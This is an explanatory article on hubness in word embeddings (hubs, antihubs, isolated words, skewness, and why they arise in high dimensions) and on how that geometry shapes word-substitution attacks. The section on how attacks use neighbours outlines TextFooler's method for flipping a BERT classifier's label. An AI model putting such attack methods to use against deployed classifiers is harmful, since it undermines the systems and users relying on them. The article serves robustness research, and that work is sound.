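# Hubness in word embeddings and its effect on word-substitution attacks

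## What does it mean for a word to have many or few neighbours?

Hubness is an imbalance in which a few points in a large collection (the hubs) are among the nearest neighbours of very many others, while many points are among the nearest neighbours of none. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, gave the effect its usual definition and found at least some hubness in most of the 50 real data sets they examined, which ranged from medical measurements to film reviews. Engineers working on music retrieval, speech recognition and fingerprint identification already regarded it as a problem.

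When a computer stores words as vectors, they become points in a space, and vocabularies show the same lopsidedness. This matters for word-substitution attacks, which replace words in a text with near neighbours to test whether a text classifier (a program that sorts texts into classes, such as favourable and unfavourable reviews) changes its answer. Such an attack is limited to the neighbours it finds. But "this word has many neighbours" can mean at least three different things, and a word can score high on one measure and zero on another.

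### Word vectors and closeness

A word embedding is a table that gives each word a vector (a list of numbers), so that words used in similar ways have vectors that are close together. The idea goes back to linguists of the 1950s, who noticed that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate it in *Speech and Language Processing* with the word "ongchoi". Someone who doesn't know the word but reads that ongchoi is good sautéed with garlic and superb over rice will guess that it is a leafy green, because spinach and chard appear in similar sentences.

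The simplest word vectors are counts of how often every other word occurs within a few words of the target. Most current tables use shorter vectors, of 50 to 1,000 numbers. A training program starts with random vectors and repeatedly moves each word's vector towards those of words that occur near it in real text and away from those of words drawn at random. Each word ends up with one vector, which is the same in every sentence.

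The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To compute it, multiply the vectors number by number, add up the products (this sum is the dot product, a · b), and divide by the two lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The other common measure is Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between the two points.

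These measures can disagree about which raw vectors are close together. Jurafsky and Martin give counts for three words alongside "pie", "data" and "computer": cherry is (442, 8, 2), digital is (5, 1683, 1670) and information is (5, 3982, 3325). As expected, the cosine is high between digital and information (0.996) and low between cherry and information (0.018). But the straight-line distance from digital to information is about 2,833, while the distance from digital to cherry is only about 2,404, so by that measure the nearest neighbour of "digital" is "cherry". This happens because frequent words have long vectors, and the vector for "information" is more than twice as long as the one for "digital".

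Dividing every vector by its own length removes the disagreement. For two vectors of length 1,

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2(a · b) = 2 − 2 cos(a, b)

and therefore

distance = √(2 − 2 cos(a, b)).

For vectors scaled to length 1, a cosine of 0.9 corresponds to a Euclidean distance of √0.2, or 0.447, a cosine of 0.7 to √0.6, or 0.775, and a cosine of 0 to √2, or 1.414. Distance falls as the cosine rises, so both measures rank a word's neighbours in the same order, and a limit stated in one can be converted into a limit in the other. The conversion is nonlinear, so lowering the cosine from 1 to 0.9 adds 0.447 to the distance, while lowering it from 0.9 to 0.7 adds only another 0.328. If the vectors have not been scaled to length 1, a Euclidean limit has no fixed equivalent in cosine.

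To list a word's neighbours, a program computes the cosine between that word's vector and every other vector in the vocabulary, then takes the words with the highest scores. Jurafsky and Martin report that in one well-known embedding table, the nearest neighbours of "frog" are frogs, toad, litoria, leptodactylidae, rana, lizard and eleutherodactylus. Several of these are scientific names for kinds of frog, and a lizard is not an amphibian. Near neighbours are often related words rather than synonyms. Even opposites such as "fast" and "slow" can be close together, so many attacks use counter-fitted vectors, which are adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.

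A word's neighbours also depend on choices made in training. Jurafsky and Martin describe an experiment with "Hogwarts", the school in the Harry Potter books. When the training program used only two words on either side as context, the nearest neighbours were other fictional schools, such as Sunnydale. When it used five, they were Dumbledore, Malfoy and "half-blood". A count of neighbours therefore applies only to a particular embedding table, and the same word may have many neighbours in one table and none in another.

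### How an attack uses neighbours

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that follows the usual pattern. The program deletes each word of a text in turn and ranks the words by how much each deletion lowers the confidence of the victim model (the classifier under attack) in the correct label. Starting with the most influential word, it looks up near neighbours in a word embedding. It discards those with a different part of speech and those that change the meaning of the sentence too much, as measured by a second model that turns whole sentences into vectors. Then it tries the rest as replacements. If one changes the predicted label, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise, the program keeps the replacement that lowers the victim's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

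A very small change can be enough to flip a model's label. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) shows a one-line review that advises readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack. The victim model correctly labelled it negative, but labelled it positive when "film" was changed to "films". An attack's success rate on a test set is the share of correctly classified texts for which it finds a version that the victim misclassifies. TextFooler cut the accuracy of BERT, a language model that Jin and colleagues had trained to classify short film reviews, from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about one word in six on average. It remains a common point of comparison. For example, *destroR* (2025), a benchmark for Bangla language models, counts it among the standard baselines.

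If the attack fetches a word's neighbours and finds none, it leaves the word unchanged, however much the victim model's decision depends on that word.

### Three counts that are easy to confuse

Attacks differ in what they count as a near neighbour, so the number of neighbours a word has depends on the attack. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) found in their survey, *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, that some attacks take the k nearest words, some take every word within a set distance, and some take only the words that meet both conditions.

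Take the k-nearest-neighbour list first. Every word has one, and it always holds exactly k words. As Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, remark, every point trivially has a nearest neighbour, even when all the others are far away. Under a fixed k, then, it makes no sense to say that one word has more neighbours than another. What varies is how often a word appears on the lists of other words. This is its k-occurrence:

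N_k(w) = the number of other words whose k-nearest-neighbour list contains w.

Suppose every pupil in a class writes down three friends. One pupil may still be named fifteen times and another not at all. A word with a very high N_k is a hub, and a word with N_k at or near zero is an antihub. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, reserve "antihub" for points with a count of exactly zero, while Radovanović and colleagues include points that appear on very few lists.

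The threshold count of a word is the number of other words within a fixed distance of it, or above a fixed cosine similarity to it. A word in a crowded part of the space may have dozens of these neighbours, while a word in a sparse part may have none. A word with a threshold count of zero is called an isolated word.

Closeness within a threshold is always mutual, so if "toad" lies within 0.775 of "frog", then "frog" lies within 0.775 of "toad". Membership of a k-nearest-neighbour list need not be mutual. Salvy and colleagues note that it often is in spaces of few dimensions but becomes highly one-sided where there is hubness. Radovanović and colleagues observe that hubness does not arise in networks that join two points whenever their distance is below a fixed limit. Threshold counts can still be very uneven, because some regions hold more words than others, but a word cannot be a neighbour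 of thousands of words while only ten are neighbours of it.

The candidate set is what an attack actually works with: the substitutes it may try for a word. Usually these are the k nearest words that also pass a similarity threshold, less any that fail further checks such as part of speech. Before those further checks,

size of the candidate set = the smaller of k and the threshold count.

When a rule combines a maximum number of neighbours, k, with a distance threshold, k limits the candidates in crowded regions and the threshold limits them in sparse ones. Rules with and without a threshold are both in current use. *S-GBT* (2026), a method for proving that a classifier withstands substitutions, defines a word's synonyms as its k nearest neighbours within a set Euclidean distance. *PivotAttack* (2026) uses a fixed number of nearest words by cosine, and its definition sets no distance limit.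 Every word therefore has candidates under that rule, but those for a word in a sparse region may have little to do with it.

### Five words on a plane

A small example helps distinguish the ways of counting a word's neighbours. A word H is at the origin of a plane, with three words around it: P at an angle of 0 degrees and a distance of 1.0, Q at 120 degrees and 1.1, and R at 240 degrees and 1.2. A fifth word, Z, is at (5, 0). P, Q and R are much further from one another than from H: the distance is 1.82 between P and Q, 1.91 between P and R, and 1.99 between Q and R. Z is 4 away from P and 5 away from H.

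Let k be 1, so that each word lists only its single nearest neighbour, and let the threshold be a radius of 1.15.

| Word | Nearest neighbour (distance) | N_1 | Words within 1.15 | Candidate set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | P (1.0) | 3 | 2 (P, Q) | P |
| P | H (1.0) | 2 | 1 (H) | H |
| Q | H (1.1) | 0 | 1 (H) | H |
| R | H (1.2) | 0 | 0 | none |
| Z | P (4.0) | 0 | 0 | none |

H is the hub of this small vocabulary, appearing on three of the five lists. Q, R and Z are antihubs, since none of them is any word's nearest neighbour. R and Z are also isolated words, because even their nearest neighbours lie outside the radius and the attack has no candidates to replace them with. Q is an antihub but not isolated, since H lies within its radius and the attack can replace Q with H.

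Radovanović and colleagues found that, in real data, points with a low N_k are often also far from their own k-th nearest neighbour, which is a standard sign of an outlier. R and Z fit this pattern, but Q does not.

A word's N_k and its number of candidates can change separately. With k = 2, the N_2 values are 4 for H, 4 for P, 2 for Q and 0 for R and Z, so Q is no longer an antihub. R and Z still have no candidates, because a longer list doesn't help a word whose neighbours are all outside the radius. Widening the radius to 1.25 gives R a candidate but doesn't change any N_k. Shrinking it to 0.9 isolates all five words, although H still has the highest N_1. A hub can be isolated because it only has to be closer to many words than their other neighbours are, and it may still be outside the radius.

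### Putting a number on the skew

For a vocabulary of thousands of words a table like this is no use, and researchers describe the whole distribution of N_k with one figure. The most common is skewness:

S(N_k) = E[(N_k − μ)³] / σ³

Here μ is the mean of N_k over all words, σ is its standard deviation, and E is the average over words. Cubing keeps the sign of each deviation and magnifies the large ones. If the high and low counts balance, the cubes cancel and the skewness is zero. It is positive when a few counts are very high and many are slightly low. In the five-word example with k = 1, the mean is 1 and the deviations are 2, 1, −1, −1 and −1. Their cubes average 1.2 and σ is √1.6, so the skewness is about 0.59. Nielsen and colleagues consider a skewness of 3 already high.

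The mean in this formula never needs measuring, because it always equals k. Each of the n words in a vocabulary contributes a list with exactly k places, so there are k × n places in all, and adding up N_k over all words counts each place once:

Σ N_k(w) = k × n

Under the constant-sum rule, words appear on an average of k neighbour lists, so when a hub appears on more than k, other words must appear on fewer. When k is 1, if any word appears on two lists, some other word appears on none. For larger k, the rule alone guarantees only that some words appear on fewer than k lists. One hub among 50,000 words would barely lower the average for the rest, but a few hundred large hubs push much of the vocabulary towards zero appearances.

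Nielsen and colleagues studied the vocabularies of five language models, in which each item (a word or a fragment of one) has its own vector. They called an item a hub if its N_10 was at least 100, ten times the average. By Euclidean distance, the model Pythia had 219 hubs, which appeared on an average of 1,543 lists each, or about 338,000 appearances in total. Pythia's vocabulary has roughly 50,000 items, each with a list of ten neighbours, so the hubs filled two thirds of the approximately 500,000 places. The other items averaged a little over three appearances each instead of ten.

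When Nielsen and colleagues scaled the same vectors to length 1, the number of hubs hardly changed, at 213, but the average hub appeared on only 188 lists and the hubs together filled about 8% of the places. The skewness fell from 28.1 to 15.6. Counting hubs alone would have missed nearly all of that difference. Before comparing two reports of hubness, it is also worth checking whether both used vectors of length 1.

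Skewness also has a weakness, because a single extreme item can dominate it. In the vocabulary of another model, OPT, again with vectors of length 1, one item appeared on 17,868 lists and the skewness was 187.7. The maximum skewness for n items is about √n, or roughly 224 for a vocabulary of 50,000, and it occurs when all the items but one are equal. A value near the maximum therefore mainly reflects that one item. The maximum also rises with vocabulary size, so very high values from vocabularies of different sizes are hard to compare.

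Some researchers therefore report a second figure. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) uses the "robinhood" score, the share of places on the lists that would have to be reassigned for every item to appear equally often. In the five-word example, two of H's three appearances and one of P's two would have to go to Q, R and Z, so the score is three out of five, or 0.6. A simpler figure is the share of items that never appear on a list (those with an N_k of zero), which is also 0.6 here.

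None of these figures measures isolation, because they all derive from N_k, which depends only on the order of a word's neighbours and not on their distances. Two tables could have identical N_k for every word, yet at a radius of 1.15 every word in one table might have a candidate while no word in the other does. Finding the isolated words requires fixing a distance threshold and counting each word's neighbours within it.

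N_k affects which words an attack uses as substitutes. A word can enter a text only if it is in another word's candidate set, so an antihub rarely or never does, while a hub can replace many different words if it lies within their thresholds. In the example, H is the only candidate for both P and Q, and Q never replaces any word. Isolation affects which words an attack can replace. If the classification of a text depends on R, the attack cannot replace R, and the classifier may look robust on that text only because R has no neighbour within 1.15.

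## Why do high-dimensional spaces produce hubs and isolated points?

In the five-word example, H was a hub because it was in the middle of the others. On a plane, ties aside, a point can be the nearest neighbour of at most five others, because with six around it, two of them would be closer to each other than to the point in the middle. Radovanović and colleagues give the limit as 2 on a line, 5 on a plane and 11 in three-dimensional space, and it grows exponentially as more dimensions are added. Word embeddings usually have 50 to 1,000 dimensions, one for each number in a vector, so geometry would allow one word to be the nearest neighbour of an entire vocabulary, though this doesn't explain why large hubs appear.

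### Hubs in random data

Hubs appear even among random points, which have no meanings that could explain the hubs. Radovanović and colleagues generated sets of 10,000 points in 3, 20 and 100 dimensions. In each set, they drew the coordinates either evenly from the range 0 to 1 (uniform data) or from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 (normal data). Using Euclidean distance, they then counted how many other points had each point among their five nearest neighbours, a count called N_5.

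| Dimensions | Skewness of N_5, uniform | Skewness of N_5, normal | Correlation with distance from mean, uniform | Correlation with distance from mean, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.121 | 0.118 | −0.018 | −0.053 |
| 20 | 1.541 | 2.055 | −0.803 | −0.877 |
| 100 | 5.445 | 19.210 | −0.865 | −0.874 |

In three dimensions, the counts are close to what randomly filled lists would produce. In 100 dimensions, a few of the normal points appear on hundreds of lists each. The last two columns give the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, between a point's N_5 and its distance from the mean of all the points. A value of −1 would mean that a point closer to the mean always has a higher count. Distance from the mean makes almost no difference in three dimensions, but by 20 dimensions it largely determines which points are hubs.

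A single extreme point can inflate skewness, so other measures are a useful check. Salvy and colleagues found that, for normally distributed data, the average count of the top 1% of points and the share of points that appear on no list also rise with the number of dimensions.

### Why central points gain

Radovanović and colleagues begin their explanation with distance concentration, the tendency of distances in high-dimensional data to become almost equal. One measure of it is the standard deviation of the points' distances from the data's mean, divided by the average of those distances. For standard normal data in d dimensions, the average distance is close to √d, while the standard deviation stays near 0.7 as d grows. The ratio therefore falls from about 0.42 in three dimensions to 0.07 in 100.

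Nearly all the points then lie in a thin shell around the mean. The middle is almost empty, even though the density of normal data is highest there, because density is the number of points per unit of volume, and in 100 dimensions the region near the centre contains a negligible share of the volume. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the same emptiness in vectors that a language model computed for passages of text. Hardly any vectors were near the overall mean, or near the cluster centres when the vectors were divided into clusters.

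The shell has some thickness, however. In 100 dimensions, the average distance from the mean is about 10, and roughly one point in fifty is at a distance of 8.6 or less, two standard deviations below the average.

Points on the inner side of the shell are closer to the rest of the data on average. Hara, Suzuki and colleagues (2016), in *Flattening the Density Gradient for Eliminating Spatial Centrality to Reduce Hubness*, give a short proof of this for squared distances. If c is the data mean and q runs over all the points, then expanding the square gives

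E‖x − q‖² = ‖x − c‖² + E‖q − c‖²

The second term is the same for every x, so a point's average squared distance to the data depends only on its distance from the mean. This is true of any data set in any number of dimensions, yet in three dimensions central points are not hubs. Being close to the mean must therefore matter more as dimensions are added.

That is the subject of Theorem 1 in the paper by Radovanović and colleagues, which concerns normal data. Let μ(d) and σ(d) be the mean and standard deviation of a point's distance from the centre in d dimensions. Take two points at distances

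λ₁(d) = μ(d) + c₁σ(d) and λ₂(d) = μ(d) + c₂σ(d), with c₁ < c₂ ≤ 0

so that neither is further out than average and the first is closer in. Write M(d, λ) for the average distance from a point at distance λ from the centre to a random point of the data, and let

Δ(d) = M(d, λ₂(d)) − M(d, λ₁(d))

Δ(d) is the first point's advantage. The theorem states that there is some d₀ such that, for every d > d₀,

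Δ(d) > 0 and Δ(d + 2) > Δ(d)

If two points keep the same relative positions as the number of dimensions grows, the more central point's advantage in average closeness to the data keeps growing. The theorem allows d₀ to be large, but in simulations it was low and often zero.

If one point is at the average distance from the centre and another is two standard deviations closer in, the formula gives a lead of about 0.59 in three dimensions, 0.90 in 20 and 0.96 in 100. The lead never exceeds 1. The standard deviation of the distances from either point to the rest of the data changes little and is about 0.85 in 100 dimensions. So the lead grows from somewhat less than one standard deviation to somewhat more, which seems too small a change to explain a rise in skewness from 0.118 to 19.210.

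Hubs also depend on how far away the nearest neighbours are. Among 10,000 normally distributed points in three dimensions, a typical point has its five nearest neighbours within a distance of about 0.19, less than a tenth of its average distance to the other points. A central point farther away than that cannot be one of the five, however close it is to the data on average. In 100 dimensions, the five nearest neighbours lie within a distance of about 11.3, and the average distance is 14.1. No point has close neighbours, so a point that is slightly closer to all the others can be among the five nearest neighbours of many of them.

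Theorem 1 describes average distances, and Radovanović and colleagues left the formal link between these distances and N_k for later work. In *On the Behavior of Intrinsically High-Dimensional Spaces*, Angiulli (2018) derived a formula for the number of k-occurrences of a given point when the number of dimensions is high but finite.

An experiment by Hara and colleagues gives more direct evidence that centrality causes the skew. They drew 1,000 points from a normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions and found that N_10 had a skewness of 2.83. They then took the squared distance between each pair of points and subtracted both points' squared distances from the mean, which cancels the advantage of being central. The skewness fell to 0.38.

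### Real data and intrinsic dimension

Real data differ from these simulations in two ways. Their coordinates depend on one another, and their points usually form clusters.

Dependence matters because it reduces the number of directions in which the data really vary. A sheet of paper crumpled into a ball has a nominal dimension of three, because it takes up three-dimensional space, but an intrinsic dimension of two, because two numbers are enough to locate any spot on it. Across their 50 real data sets, Radovanović and colleagues found that the skewness of N_10 had a Spearman correlation of 0.62 with the nominal dimension and 0.80 with an estimate of the intrinsic dimension.

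Correlations across such different data sets could have other causes, so the researchers also changed the intrinsic dimension directly. They shuffled the values within each column of a data set, which keeps each column's values but destroys the dependence between columns. One set describes each of 2,000 handwritten digits with 216 numbers, but its estimated intrinsic dimension is only about 8.5. Shuffling raised its skewness from 0.83 to 5.49. Skewness also rose considerably in the great majority of the high-dimensional sets.

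The 2,000 film reviews in the collection, stored as word frequencies in 11,885 dimensions, did not follow this pattern. Their skewness fell from 8.80 to 7.25 after shuffling. Still, the number of columns in an embedding table is a poor guide to its hubness, because a table with 300 numbers per word may not behave like random data in 300 dimensions.

In clustered data, hubs tend to be near the centres of the clusters rather than near the overall mean. For the handwritten digits, N_10 had a correlation of −0.11 with distance from the overall mean and −0.69 with distance from the nearest cluster centre. Part of this difference arises because Radovanović and colleagues chose the number of clusters that made the second correlation strongest. But they found a similar pattern in most of the data sets, which makes sense if the mechanism that produces hubs operates within each cluster. A vocabulary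 could then have separate hubs in different regions, such as one among place names and another among chemical names.

### Dimension or density?

Low and colleagues challenged this account in 2013. They argued that density gradients cause hubness, meaning that the data are denser in some places than in others, and that the edge of a data set is an especially sharp gradient. They reported experiments in which high-dimensional data had no hubs and low-dimensional data did. If they are right, the simulations above show hubs because of how researchers generate random points, not because of dimension itself.

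There is good evidence for part of this. Mathematicians had already studied points scattered evenly through infinite space, with no centre or edge. In that setting, N_k approaches a Poisson distribution with mean k as dimensions are added. This is the distribution we would expect if the lists were filled at random, and it has no hubs. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2009), in *Nearest Neighbors in High-Dimensional Data*, simulated this case and found that the skew appeared as soon as they added boundaries.

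If we cut a cube with sides of length 1 out of such an endless scatter, and the space has enough dimensions, the nearest neighbour of almost any point in the cube is outside it. Once the outside points are removed, each of these points has a new nearest neighbour inside the cube, and points closer to the centre are the most likely to be that neighbour. Most of a high-dimensional cube is near its walls. With 100 independent coordinates spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 87% of points have at least one coordinate within 0.01 of a wall.

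A density gradient alone doesn't produce large hubs, however. Hara and colleagues plot normally distributed data on a line and draw an arrow from each point to its nearest neighbour. The arrows tend to point inwards, towards the denser middle, but no point can receive more than two of them. On a plane, where the arrows also tend to point inwards, the limit is five. Large hubs need both a gradient, which makes the arrows point the same way, and many dimensions, which leave room for many arrows to end at one point.

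Li and colleagues varied the dimension while keeping a gradient. They generated normally distributed data and placed an extra vector at the centre. In 10 dimensions, this vector was the nearest neighbour of almost none of the points, but from 100 dimensions upwards it dominated, and in 1,000 dimensions it was the nearest neighbour of practically all of them. The effect weakened as they added points, because each point then had closer neighbours of its own.

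An older theorem by Newman and Rinott, which Radovanović and colleagues discuss at length, puts both conditions into one statement. It applies when the coordinates are independent and follow the same distribution. Take three random values X, Y and Z of one coordinate and let

β = correlation between (X − Y)² and (X − Z)²

If β is above zero, some values of X are generally close to other values, so the coordinate has something like a centre, which it lacks if β is zero. As the number of dimensions and then the number of points go to infinity, the distribution of N_1 approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1 when β is zero. When β is positive, the share of points with an N_1 of zero (antihubs) approaches 100%, while the variance of N_1 grows without limit because a tiny number of points become enormous hubs.

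β is 1/7 for uniform coordinates and 1/4 for normal coordinates, which fits the higher skewness of the normal data in 100 dimensions. The order of the two limits also matters. If the number of dimensions stays fixed while the number of points grows without limit, hubs disappear in all the settings that mathematicians have studied, so hubness depends on the number of dimensions relative to the number of points.

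The two sides therefore agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Both explanations require some positions to be better placed than others, because of either a central peak or an edge, and Radovanović and colleagues describe boundaries as the counterpart of centrality. Low and colleagues are right that high dimension alone is not sufficient, but the rise in skewness for normal data from 0.118 to 19.210 is hard to explain without giving dimension a large part. *Explaining Hubness by the Expected k-occurrences* (Reyes, 2025) likewise relates hubness to both dimension and changes in density, and adds that a more central point doesn't necessarily have a higher count.

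The dispute matters less for real data. Tomašev and Mladenić note in *Class imbalance and the curse of minority hubs* (2013) that high-dimensional data without boundaries need not have hubs, but that such data are rare in practice. A vocabulary is finite, and there is no reason to expect its words to be spread evenly.

### When cosine similarity prevents hubs

In the simulations of Radovanović and colleagues, the one clear exception was normal data compared by cosine, which had no hubs even in 100 dimensions. Cosine compares only directions, and normal data centred on the origin are spread evenly across all directions, so no direction is more central than another.

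Uniform data did develop hubs under cosine similarity. Its coordinates are all between 0 and 1, so every vector points roughly towards (1, 1, …, 1), and this shared direction acts as a new centre.

An identity that Li and colleagues use shows how this works. Scale all vectors to length 1 and average them. Let L be the length of the average vector and h its direction. Then for any vector x in the set,

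average cosine between x and all the vectors = L × cos(x, h)

If the vectors' directions balance out, L is zero and every vector has an average cosine of zero. If the vectors share a common direction, L is positive, and those closest to that direction have the highest average cosine.

Suppose L is 0.5. A vector with a cosine of 0.6 to the common direction then has an average cosine of 0.30, and one with a cosine of 0.4 has an average of 0.20. This difference of 0.10 is substantial, because in 300 dimensions the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.06. Scaling word vectors to length 1 therefore doesn't necessarily prevent hubs. Subtracting the mean vector first can reduce hubness under cosine similarity, but not under Euclidean distance, because shifting all the points together leaves the distances between them unchanged.

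Li and colleagues also tested cosine on real text vectors, which represented passages rather than single words. They divided the vectors into clusters of about 100 and added an artificial vector at the centre of each. For at least 74% of the real vectors, the added vector was closer by cosine than any other real vector. The test shows how often a vector at the centre would be the nearest neighbour, but not that any real passage has a vector there.

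### Neighbours within a fixed distance

So far the counts have come from lists of fixed length. A calculation for normal data in 100 dimensions shows that counts of neighbors within a fixed distance are also uneven, although one might expect otherwise from the remark by Radovanović and colleagues that hubness does not arise under a fixed distance limit.

For a point at distance r from the centre, the squared distance to a random data point has mean 100 + r² and variance 200 + 4r². We set the threshold at a squared distance of 130, which is a radius of 11.4, and compare a point 10 from the centre, which is about average, with one about two standard deviations closer in and another about two standard deviations further out.

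| Distance from centre | Mean squared distance to the data | Standard deviation | Share of points within the radius (bell curve) | Share, allowing for skew | Expected neighbours among 10,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6 | 174 | 22.3 | 2.4% | 1.7% | about 170 |
| 10 | 200 | 24.5 | 0.2% | 0.07% | about 7 |
| 11.4 | 230 | 26.8 | 0.01% | 0.001% | fewer than 0.1 |

The bell curve overstates all three shares because squared distances have a longer tail on the high side. The next column approximately corrects for this, which sharpens the contrast between the points. The central point has more than twenty times as many neighbours as the average point, while the outer point is isolated because it usually has none.

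How uneven threshold counts are depends on the density of the data. Herrmann, Barthélemy and Provero showed in *Connectivity Distribution of Spatial Networks* that when the density is regular, very high threshold counts are rare because their frequency falls off faster than exponentially. When the data are concentrated sharply enough in some places, the counts can instead follow a power law, which has a long tail of very high values.

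Otsuka (2026), in *Maximum degree for random geometric graphs in the connectivity regime and beyond*, showed where the points with the most neighbours lie when the number of dimensions is fixed and the number of points grows. If the density has a single smooth peak, these points gather ever more tightly around it. If the density is uniform across a cube, they are scattered evenly over the cube, and for large enough neighbourhoods the highest neighbour count is barely above the average. These results concern crowded spaces of few dimensions, so they don't give figures for an embedding table, but they confirm that a density gradient makes threshold counts uneven even in low dimensions.

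Isolated points, at the other extreme from hubs, tend to be where the data are sparse. Adding data doesn't always reduce isolation. *Isolation and connectivity in random geometric graphs with self-similar intensity measures* (2017) considers points on a line that gradually become sparser. A small sample probably has no points in the sparse outer region, but a larger one does, and many of them are isolated. Enlarging a vocabulary could have a similar effect if the added words are mostly in sparse regions.

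Distance concentration also makes isolation very sensitive to the choice of radius. Among 10,000 normal points in 100 dimensions, the mean number of neighbours per point rises from below 0.1 within a radius of 10 to about 26 within 11.4 and about 640 within 12.6. The mean of 26 is higher than the 7 in the table, which is for a point at the average distance from the centre, because central points have far more neighbours and raise the mean. Real vocabularies are clustered and have lower intrinsic dimensions, so their neighbour counts should rise more gradually with radius, but a threshold that suits one embedding table may still be far too strict or too loose for another.

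Isolated points also make hubs larger. An isolated point is far from all its neighbours, so its k-nearest-neighbour list tends to consist of points near the centre of the data or of the nearest cluster.

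## Which words are hubs in real vocabularies?

Hubs tend to lie near the centre of the data or of a cluster, but we can't tell from this alone which words they are. In real vocabularies, some researchers found that the hubs are the most common words in the language, while others found dates, misspellings and fragments of computer code. Both findings can be right, because the researchers measured closeness differently and counted the neighbours of different things.

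### Three million words

The largest of these vocabularies has 3 million entries, each with a vector of 300 numbers produced by word2vec, a training program, trained on Google News articles. In *Parameter Free Hierarchical Graph-Based Clustering for Analyzing Continuous Word Embeddings*, Trost and Klakow (2017) linked every entry to its nearest neighbour and counted the links each entry received, which is its N_1. About 1.8 million entries, or 60%, received none. If the links had been random, N_1 would have followed a Poisson distribution with mean 1, and 1/e of the entries, or 37%, would have received none.

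Since N_1 must average 1, the other 1.2 million entries received 2.5 links each on average. The counts have a heavy tail that looks like a power law, so a few entries received far more links than the rest.

Only 6.7% of entries were the nearest neighbour of their own nearest neighbour, which makes about 100,000 pairs. A path that starts at an entry that is no other entry's nearest neighbour, and keeps moving to the nearest neighbour, ends at one of these pairs after 6.6 steps on average. Nearly every step leads to a shorter vector. In the chain from "Plunging" to "Plummeting", "Falling" and "falling", for example, each vector is shorter than the one before.

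This inward drift has a lot to do with the choice of distance. Trost and Klakow used Euclidean distance without first scaling the vectors to length 1, and that favours short vectors. For any two vectors v and w,

‖v − w‖² = ‖v‖² + ‖w‖² − 2‖v‖‖w‖ cos(v, w)

Suppose a word's vector v has length 3. A related word whose vector also has length 3, and whose cosine with v is 0.5, is at a distance of 3.00. A word with a cosine of only 0.2 is slightly closer, at 2.97, if its vector has length 1. In the extreme case, the other word's vector is at the origin, and its distance from v is the length of v. Another vector as long as v is closer than that only if its cosine with v is above 0.5. If all the other vectors had the same length, a vector at the origin would be the nearest neighbour of every word whose highest cosine with another word is below 0.5.

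Differences in vector length may therefore account for much of the 60% figure. It may not hold for vectors of length 1, which an attack in effect uses when it ranks neighbours by cosine.

Trost and Klakow found that the centre of the space contains mainly rare entries that are not common nouns, verbs or adjectives, while words of those three classes lie further out, at distances of three to four. Since the links lead inwards, many of the hubs are probably rare entries, but Trost and Klakow don't list the entries with the most links.

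### Short vectors in language models

Short vectors also distort the neighbour lists of tokens, the words and word fragments that make up a large language model's vocabulary. Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, studied this through estimates of intrinsic dimension rather than k-occurrences. The usual estimators compare the distances to a token's first few neighbours and return a very high dimension when those distances are almost equal. A group of short vectors near the origin inflates the estimate because they are the nearest neighbours of most other tokens, all at about the same distance.

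The estimates for six Pythia models ranged from 25 to 122 and were highest for the largest models. Deleting the shortest tenth of the vectors lowered them to between 9.5 and 17, while deleting a random tenth raised them slightly. A few hundred short vectors were enough to cause all of the distortion.

Scaling the vectors to length 1 worked about as well as deleting the short ones, except in the model GLM-4.7, which has 485 vectors that are almost zero and all point the same way. Scaling moves these vectors to a single point, so their tokens fill all five places in the nearest-neighbor lists of nearby tokens. Scaling removes the advantage of being short, but meaningless tokens can still form a hub if their vectors share a direction.

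Quemy found that rarer tokens tended to have shorter vectors in seven models, as might be expected, since training moves their vectors least often. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, however, the shortest vectors belonged to frequent tokens. The hubs by Euclidean distance may therefore be rare tokens in one model and frequent tokens in another, depending on which ones training leaves near the origin.

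### Hubs under cosine similarity

Hubs can arise even with cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. In *Improving Zero-Shot Learning by Mitigating the Hubness Problem*, Dinu, Lazaridou and Baroni (2014) looked for them in a word2vec vocabulary of 200,000 Italian words. For each of 1,500 English test words with known Italian translations, they listed the 20 Italian words closest to the translation's own vector. They also used a linear map, learned from 5,000 translation pairs, to convert the English word's vector into a position in the Italian space, and listed the 20 Italian words closest to that position.

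With the translations' own vectors, no Italian word appeared on more than 11 lists. With the converted ("mapped") vectors, the highest N_20 was 40 for one version of the formula and 57 for another.

These numbers are high for only 1,500 lists. The lists had 30,000 places in all, an average of 0.15 for each of the 200,000 Italian words. A count of 11 is more than 70 times the average, and a count of 40 is more than 260 times. Still, a word with a count of 11 is not much of a hub, because eleven test words on the same topic could produce that count by having a neighbour in common.

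The largest hub listed for the mapped vectors was the string "blockmonthoff", with an N_20 of 40. The dates 04.02.05 and 11/09/2002 had values of 26 and 20, the place name "limassol" had 25, and the ordinary word "and" had 23.

Dinu and colleagues describe the hubs as mostly "garbage" low-frequency words, although "and" hardly fits that description. Some hubs displaced correct translations. For example, the Italian entry closest to the mapped vector for "backwardness" was the date 11/09/2002. Dinu and colleagues' re-ranking method corrected this error. The hubs also tended to be close to the mean of the test vectors, as the centrality account predicts, but the correlation was only 0.30.

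A word-substitution attack normally starts from a word's own vector and looks for neighbours in the same table, so its neighbour lists resemble the first kind, with the maximum of 11. The garbage strings, which come from the second kind, are good evidence that a conversion between languages can create hubs, but weak evidence about which substitutes an attack will find.

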